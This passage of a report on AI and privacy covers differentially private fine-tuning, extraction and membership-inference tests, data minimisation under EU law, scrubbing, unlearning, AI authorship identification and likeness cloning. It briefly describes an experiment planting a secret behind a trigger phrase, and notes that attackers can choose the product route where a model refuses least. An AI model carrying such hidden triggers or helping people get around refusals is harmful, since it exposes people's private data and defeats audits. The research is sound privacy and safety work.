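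One reason for the difference is that the guarantee has to hold against a much stronger attacker. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that DP-SGD protects the weights, while users of a deployed model usually have access only to its output. Noor and colleagues' attacker could send prompts but not inspect the weights. The definition of differential privacy also allows for an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset and exactly which change in the model to look for.

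A model also needs a stronger signal to repeat a secret than to retain a detectable trace of it. In this experiment, a canary with fifty copies appeared in about one of every 26 batches, while the software added noise after every batch to all the weights it was training. An attacker who knew exactly where to look might still find a trace of the canary in the weights, even though the model couldn't output it.

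A company could reasonably treat the result as evidence that differentially private fine-tuning reduces extraction in similar conditions, but it couldn't promise a customer with fifty records that extraction is mathematically impossible.

### Testing private models

Che and colleagues found similarly strong protection when they fine-tuned Pythia-410M on canaries with up to eight copies. They measured how much including a canary raised the probability the model gave its tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without differential privacy, the increase grew from 0.007 with one copy to 0.552 with eight. With epsilons from 0.05 to 16, the change was never larger than 0.006, and they extracted nothing. But these results test the mathematical limit in only eight of the 28 combinations of epsilon and copy count, because in the others the limit was too loose for a violation to be visible.

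In one such test, on a model with an epsilon of 4, Che and colleagues could reproduce 32.1% of the easily guessed canaries from general language patterns alone. They reproduced none of the 39 that were harder to guess. Extracting an easily guessed canary is therefore not evidence that private training has failed.

Tests can also miss a leak because they use the wrong prompts. Che and colleagues fine-tuned two unprotected models on documents in which a secret followed a special trigger phrase. The models repeated the secret at least 98% of the time after the trigger, but almost never after the text that an auditor would normally use as the prompt. Planting such a trigger requires control over the training, so the experiment is only weak evidence about accidental leaks. But it shows why a failed extraction attempt is weaker evidence than a tight mathematical limit, which applies to every possible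 prompt.

Marek and colleagues report the least reassuring results. They fine-tuned Pythia-1B with several methods and attacked it using a reference model trained the same way on different data. The table shows the average AUC for membership inference.

| Fine-tuning data | No privacy | Epsilon 8 | Epsilon 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the pretraining data | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Different from the pretraining data | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

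Marek and colleagues conclude that an epsilon of 8 leaves a real risk and that sensitive data needs an epsilon below 0.1. They also find that LoRA generally gives the best balance of privacy and performance.

The results at an epsilon of 0.1 are doubtful. If the training satisfied its stated guarantee and the test was fair, the AUC couldn't exceed about 0.525 except by chance, but one result was 0.80. For full fine-tuning on a collection of books, the AUC was even slightly higher at an epsilon of 0.1 (0.77) than at 8 (0.75). The team reported the best result from a search over the attack's settings, which can inflate the score. A flaw in the test data or the privacy calculation could also explain the high scores.

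A simpler attack, which used the original Pythia-1B as the reference, had an average AUC of about 0.51 at an epsilon of 0.1 and between 0.51 and 0.55 at an epsilon of 8. Neither attack's results at 8 contradict the guarantee, which permits an AUC of almost 1 at that epsilon. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that an epsilon of 8 may not hide membership from a strong attacker, but poor evidence about how much protection an epsilon of 0.1 provides.

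### The cost for unusual people

Private training reduces accuracy more for some people than for others. A model can learn a common pattern from thousands of records, even if each one has little influence. But it has to learn rare information from the gradients of the few records that contain it, and clipping shrinks those gradients while noise obscures them.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues analysed this effect mathematically for a simple neural network in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026). They then trained image classifiers on handwritten digits and small photos. Accuracy was nearly the same for typical and atypical images without differential privacy, but markedly lower for the atypical ones with an epsilon of 8.

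The experiment used images, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a language model. If language models behave the same way, a hospital's model trained with differential privacy would be least reliable for patients with rare conditions. Those patients may also be harmed most if a model trained without it memorises their records, because unusual details make them easier to recognise.

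### What the guarantee doesn't cover

The guarantee applies only to training, so a model can still use Hanna's photo or posts if someone supplies them, or pages about her that an agent finds on the web.

Researchers have proposed separate protections for data that people supply when using a model. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) applies a local form of differential privacy, which randomises the text before anyone else receives it. *Profile-DP* (2026) is about user profiles that personalise a model's answers. These methods can help people who choose to share their own data, but they don't help Hanna if a stranger already has her photo or voice clip and has no reason to protect it.

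A differentially private model can still infer things about people from general patterns. It can learn from thousands of other records what piano tuners earn, and use this to estimate Hanna's income once someone mentions her job. The definition of differential privacy compares a model trained with her records to one trained without them, and both could make the same estimate. Preventing such inferences would mean preventing the model from learning about piano tuners at all.

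*On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (2026) warns that someone might use a differential privacy guarantee to justify releasing a model without further review. Even a strict user-level guarantee covers only what a person contributed, and much of the information about Hanna may come from other people. If twelve organisations list her phone number on their websites and the developer treats each website as a user, a user-level epsilon of 2 becomes an epsilon of 24 for her number.

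## What is gained by collecting, keeping and sharing less data?

Reducing the data about a person helps most when a model needs many copies or posts, and hardly at all when one sample is enough. Cutting the copies of a phone number in fine-tuning data from twenty to one can nearly end extraction, but a likeness can still be made if forty photos are cut to one. Data minimisation can also protect information that differential privacy doesn't cover, such as a customer file or text pasted into a chatbot, but it can't retrieve copies that strangers already have.

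### The legal duty

Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose it is used for. California requires a business's collection, use, retention and sharing of personal information to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to its purposes. *SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a review of data minimisation in machine learning, reports that violations have led to fines of hundreds of millions of dollars. It also stresses that these laws define personal data broadly, as anything that can be linked to a person directly or indirectly. Hanna's forum posts can therefore qualify even though they carry only a username.

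Which data is necessary depends on the purpose. A company doesn't need its customers' phone numbers to train a model that sorts complaints, but it does need its staff's numbers to train a chatbot that gives out staff contact details.

The EU's national data protection authorities coordinate their interpretation of the GDPR through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a developer may be able to train a model without people's consent if it has a "legitimate interest" in doing so. The developer must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, and show that there is no less intrusive way to pursue it and that people's rights don't outweigh it. Minimisation matters mainly for the second requirement, where authorities should examine how much personal data the developer uses. For the third requirement, they may consider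 whether people could expect this use, including whether they know that their data is online, and Hanna may not know about all twelve pages that list her number.

The opinion also says that a trained model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it and the chance of obtaining such data through ordinary queries are both insignificant, given all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The GDPR may then no longer apply to running the model. In a webinar, the EDPB (2025) listed the choice of sources, minimisation, training methods and controls on the output as relevant evidence. The opinion's summary gives no percentage for "insignificant". If the canaries in Noor and colleagues' experiment had been real phone numbers, the model that repeated 64.4% of those with ten copies would clearly fail. A model that repeats one number in a thousand is harder to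 classify, and authorities have to judge it individually.

The European Data Protection Board considers that if a developer unlawfully trains a model on personal data but then makes the model anonymous, the earlier violation should not affect the model's later use.

### The EU's proposed changes

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would change the GDPR and other digital laws. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the package would let companies rely on legitimate interest to train and run AI, subject to conditions. It would also stop treating pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, as personal data for a company without the means to re-identify the people in it.

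White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states rejected the new definition when they agreed their position in October 2026. The deanonymisation experiments support their caution. If an AI agent can identify many forum users for $1 to $4 each, few companies can credibly say they lack the means to identify people.

The member states did keep a clause on AI training. It would let companies with a legitimate interest train on personal data without pseudonymising it, and would give people a right to object (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027, and only then can the two sides negotiate. Until they finish, the existing GDPR applies.

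In *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), the think tank CERRE welcomes the clause because it would remove legal uncertainty that has held back European developers. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the EU's data protection authorities saw no need for the clause, and asked for more transparency and a clear right to object if it stays. The strongest objection comes from the privacy campaign group noyb, which argues in *AI* that companies could use decades of personal data with virtually no restrictions, because the text would presume that their interests prevail. It adds that the safeguards in the member states' version only repeat existing duties.

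Developers can already rely on legitimate interest under the EDPB's opinion, so the dispute is mostly about whether they would still have to justify it in each case. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* reports that the Commission's version kept the balancing test and listed data minimisation and an unconditional right to object among the safeguards. If noyb reads the member states' version correctly, that version would remove much of the balancing test. The duty to minimise would remain, but it restricts little when the purpose is as broad as training a general AI model, because a developer could call almost any text useful for that.

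### Fewer people or fewer details

An organisation can minimise its data by keeping records on fewer people or by keeping less about each person. Early research mostly examined how small a dataset could become before a system worked noticeably worse. Biega and colleagues studied this for personalised recommendations in 2020, and in 2022 Shanmugam and colleagues proposed using the performance curve to decide when to stop collecting data. *Only Whats Necessary* (2026) describes the general rule as stopping once more data brings little improvement.

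A rule that limits collection to the data needed avoids waste but doesn't necessarily protect anyone. In Park and colleagues' digital twin experiment, a random fifth of the interview provided about three-quarters of the benefit of the full interview. A company that kept only that fifth would hold 80% less data about each person and could still predict their answers almost as well.

In *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning* (2024), Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues tested whether smaller datasets are also more private. They had software blank out individual entries in bank customers' financial records and in images of handwritten digits, while keeping a model trained on the remaining data accurate. On the bank data, the software could remove 81% of the entries with a 2% drop in accuracy, and 94% with a 5% drop.

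The researchers then simulated an attacker who has a person's full original record and tries to find that person in the reduced dataset. The attacker ranks the records from the most to the least likely match:

re-identification risk = average of (1 / rank of the correct record)

The risk is 1 if the correct record always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. For the digit images, the risk stayed close to 1 with most methods even when only about 20% of the data remained. The remaining pixels were enough to tell one image from another.

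Removing whole records at random lowered the risk roughly in proportion to the amount removed. Removing the least useful types of information from every record did little, because the remaining types could still single people out. The lower risk from removing records is an average that includes the people who were deleted. They can no longer be found in the dataset, but Staab and colleagues point out that the people whose records remain are still exposed.

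The simulated attacker is unusually strong, and images of digits are a poor substitute for personal profiles. But the experiment shows that the size of a dataset is a bad measure of its privacy. It also casts doubt on the idea that one particular set of data is "necessary". When Ganesh and colleagues ran the same software five times on the bank data, removing 75% of the entries each time, the sets it kept overlapped by at most 26%. An organisation can often choose among several equally useful sets, and some are more private than others. On the digit images, software that also accounted for the distinctiveness of each type of information cut the re-identification risk by more than half for the same loss of accuracy.

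The choice of details matters in the same way for Hanna, a piano tuner whose posts mention her town, her job and her birth month, March. If 1 in 10,000 people is a piano tuner, her town of 80,000 would have about eight, and on average fewer than one of them would have a birthday in March. About eight people would fit the description if she left out the month, and about 67,000 worldwide if she left out the town instead.

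### Removing repeated text

Deduplication removes repeated text before training. The canary experiments suggest that this can prevent most extraction in fine-tuning, although with some training settings a model reproduced even secrets that occurred only once.

The effect of deduplication also depends on what the software treats as a repetition. If it compares whole pages or long passages, it will remove eleven of twelve identical directory pages with Hanna's number. It will keep all twelve if each organisation wrote its own page, and the varied wording can make it easier for a model to answer a direct question about her. To limit how often the number occurs, a developer has to count occurrences of the number itself. This is fairly easy in a company's customer records but harder across the web, where people write the same number in different formats.

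### Removing personal details

Developers can also find and remove contact details in training data, which is often called scrubbing. Programs that use a language model to recognise personal data are slightly more accurate than simple pattern matching, but too slow for a pretraining dataset. Subramani and colleagues therefore wrote improved patterns and rules, ran them on the Pile, and checked samples by hand to estimate how many matches were correct. The last column is calculated from their estimates.

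| Type | Matches | Estimated real details | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million | 77% |
| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 4.4 million | 57% |
| Phone numbers | 1.3 million | 278,000 | 22% |
| Phone numbers with country code | 172,000 | 29,000 | 17% |

Many other strings look like phone numbers. One false match was 2147483647, a number that is common in computer code and begins with the Dallas area code. An earlier set of filters, used by the developers of Dolma (the dataset behind the OLMo models), did far worse. Almost none of its matches were real phone numbers.

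Developers lose some harmless text to false matches, but a missed number can harm someone. Subramani and colleagues measured only precision, so their results don't show how many real details the filters missed. The phone filters also match only US and Canadian formats, so they aren't designed to find German numbers.

Removing one person's details can also affect other people. Subramani and colleagues cite 2025 work by Borkar and colleagues as evidence that better filtering can also reduce memorisation of details the filter missed.

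### What scrubbed text still reveals

Removing every contact detail still leaves the subjects people write about. Those subjects were enough for Lermen and colleagues' agent to identify most of the forum users it searched for, and for models to infer personal attributes from anonymised Reddit profiles.

Part of a detail can also be revealing. Subramani and colleagues note that the last three characters of an email address, such as ".nl", can show which country the owner lives in.

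Staab and colleagues observe that many privacy studies focus on explicit identifiers and overlook less obvious or publicly available data that the law may also cover. Scrubbing explicit identifiers therefore protects Hanna well from a model that would repeat her phone number, but poorly from an agent that works out who she is. To guard against the agent, a developer or forum would have to remove or blur her town and job, details that may make some of her posts useful.

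### Keeping less and sending less

Staab and colleagues describe six points at which an attacker could obtain data or learn about it. Four occur while data is being collected and prepared, whether for training or for later use. The other two are storage and the trained model. Minimising data early usually protects the later points too. If Hanna never gives a company her birthday, the company can't leak it from a database or from a model. Differentially private training, by contrast, protects only against attacks on the model and assumes that everyone who handled the data earlier was trustworthy.

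Shorter retention reduces the time during which someone can steal the stored data. If the chance of a breach is h in any year and data stays in storage for T years, then:

chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − h)^T

If a company's records about a person have a 3% chance of leaking each year, the chance that they leak at least once is 26% if the company keeps them for ten years and 3% if it keeps them for one. Deleting the records doesn't affect a model the company has already trained on them or copies it has already shared.

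People and companies can also send a model less data when they use it, and the results need not be worse. In the purchase prediction experiment, a small model did better when given seven well-chosen answers than when given a person's full survey history. Someone who wants a chatbot to improve a letter can usually leave out the address and account number.

Trimming the text doesn't help if the software adds personal data itself. In an early test by Desai and colleagues, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code cited the account holder's email address when explaining how it had identified that person as a text's author. The team therefore ran most of its identification tests through the developer interface, which doesn't give the model this information.

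### Deletion and unlearning

Deleting old posts can prevent an agent from finding them with a web search if no archive has kept copies. It can also keep them out of the training data of future models. Desai and colleagues stress that deletion does not change existing models, because what a model has learned about a writer stays in its weights.

Sharing less could make people much harder for future models to recognise, because Fable 5.2 recognised prolific Reddit users far more often than occasional ones. But that comparison doesn't show what would happen if a prolific user deleted most of their posts, and someone who writes about a distinctive subject might still be recognisable from very few posts.

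The only certain way to remove a person's data from a finished model is to retrain it without that data, which is very expensive for a large model. Unlearning methods instead adjust the existing weights so that the model stops producing certain information, but it is hard to prove that this worked. Che and colleagues trained models to output a secret only after a trigger phrase. Similarly, a model could pass an unlearning test and still output Hanna's number in response to a prompt that nobody tested. Under the EDPB's standard for anonymous models, a developer would need to show that this is very unlikely.

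### Rewording a text with AI

A writer who can't remove their older work from a model can try to make new texts harder to recognise. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon reword texts to hide the author's style while keeping the meaning. They made two versions of each text and asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Argon who had written them. The table shows how often the models named the right person.

| Texts | Model | Original | Reworded |
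|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Reddit comments | Argon | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Private peer reviews | Both | about 41% | about 15% |
| Public peer reviews | Both | 21–24% | about 15% |
| Stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

For Reddit comments, rewording prevented a little over a third of Opus 5.5's correct identifications. It helped least with research papers, probably because a paper's topic and methods reveal a lot about who wrote it. Correct identifications fell sharply for private reviews, but that result is harder to interpret because only six people wrote them.

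Rewording also did little to protect well-known writers. Opus 5.5 named the author of 32 out of 34 stories by writers it rated very familiar, and an average of 27.5 after the stories were reworded. The team didn't report this test for Fable 5.2, which was better at identifying who wrote the original texts, so the remaining risk may be higher than these numbers show.

Having AI write the whole text may hide the author better. Models named the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of the public reviews that detection software labelled as AI-generated. This isn't a controlled comparison, since reviewers who rely on AI may also be less well known. A writer who uses an online service also has to send it their original text or notes, so the provider may still be able to identify them even if readers can't.

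### When a model refuses

Model developers could prevent some identifications by training models to refuse. In Claude Code, Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments (about 26%). Through the developer interface, the same model gave no answer for 14 (1.1%). Anthropic's systems blocked three of those 14 requests, and the model declined the other eleven.

The difference shows that models can refuse more often, but also that a refusal rate measured in one product may not apply to another. An attacker can use whichever route leads to the fewest refusals. Fable 5.2 also sometimes answered that the author was "anonymous", usually because it found too little evidence. Of its 162 written refusals and "anonymous" answers across all the texts, only 50 mentioned privacy or the risk of naming the wrong person.

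Stricter refusals would also affect legitimate uses, such as finding the author of an old document. Desai and colleagues still recommend them, and told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publication.

### The same reduction, different results

The experiments in earlier sections allow a rough comparison of what a person gains when others have less of their data.

| Outcome | With more data | With less data |
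|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B repeats a planted contact detail | 94.7% with 20 copies | 0% with 1 copy |
| An attacker matches two accounts through film reviews, at 90% precision | 48.1% with 10 or more shared films | 3.1% with 1 shared film |
| Fable 5.2 names the account behind a comment | 69% with more than 500 recent posts | 13% with 1 to 50 posts |
| A twin answers survey questions correctly | 69.4% with a full interview | 67.1% with a fifth of it |
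| An image generator produces a likeness | Possible with 40 photos | Possible with 1 photo |

The first two reductions nearly eliminate the risk, the third lowers it a lot, and the last two change little. The film and comment figures come from comparing different people, so they may overstate how much one person would gain by posting less.

The difference comes from what a model has to learn about the person. A phone number is arbitrary, so a model that answers from its weights must have learned the exact digits, and repetition strengthens that memory. A face generator can get most of what it needs from one clear photo, so Hanna gains almost nothing by deleting even thirty-nine of her forty photos. She would have to remove all of them, including any that friends or an employer posted.

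Halving Hanna's fifteen-second voice clip would probably make no difference either, because some cloning systems used only about five seconds. When a prompt included samples of someone's writing so that a model could imitate their style, most of the benefit came from the first two. Minimising data still limits what a stranger can learn from the images and texts themselves, such as where Hanna lives, but it doesn't prevent imitation once a few samples are public.

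### When one sample is enough

If a few samples are already public, protection has to restrict what people do with them. A provider can require users to confirm that they have permission to copy a face or voice, or ask the person being copied to record a set sentence. These checks apply only on services that use them. Some voice cloning models are free to download, and people can train image adapters on a home computer, where no provider reviews the request. Providers may also add protections only after harm has occurred, as xAI did in January 2026 when it restricted Grok's image editing.

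Image-protection tools make small, barely noticeable changes to a photo's pixels to prevent a model from learning the face correctly. Resizing, compressing or cleaning up the picture can weaken the effect, and changes designed against one model may not work against another. The tools also can't protect copies that others have already made. For Hanna, a single unprotected photo would defeat the purpose of protecting the other 39.

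Laws on likeness and intimate images apply however little data someone used. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced in June that members had approved a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make people in photos appear undressed, as part of wider changes to the EU's AI law. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the member states' final approval of changes to the AI rules later that month.

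In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It gave online platforms a year to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects people's voices, as well as their names and images, against unauthorised commercial use. People who have been imitated can use such laws to have material removed or seek compensation, but they usually have to discover the imitation first. If someone uses a cloned voice in a private phone call, there may be no material to remove and no known person to sue.
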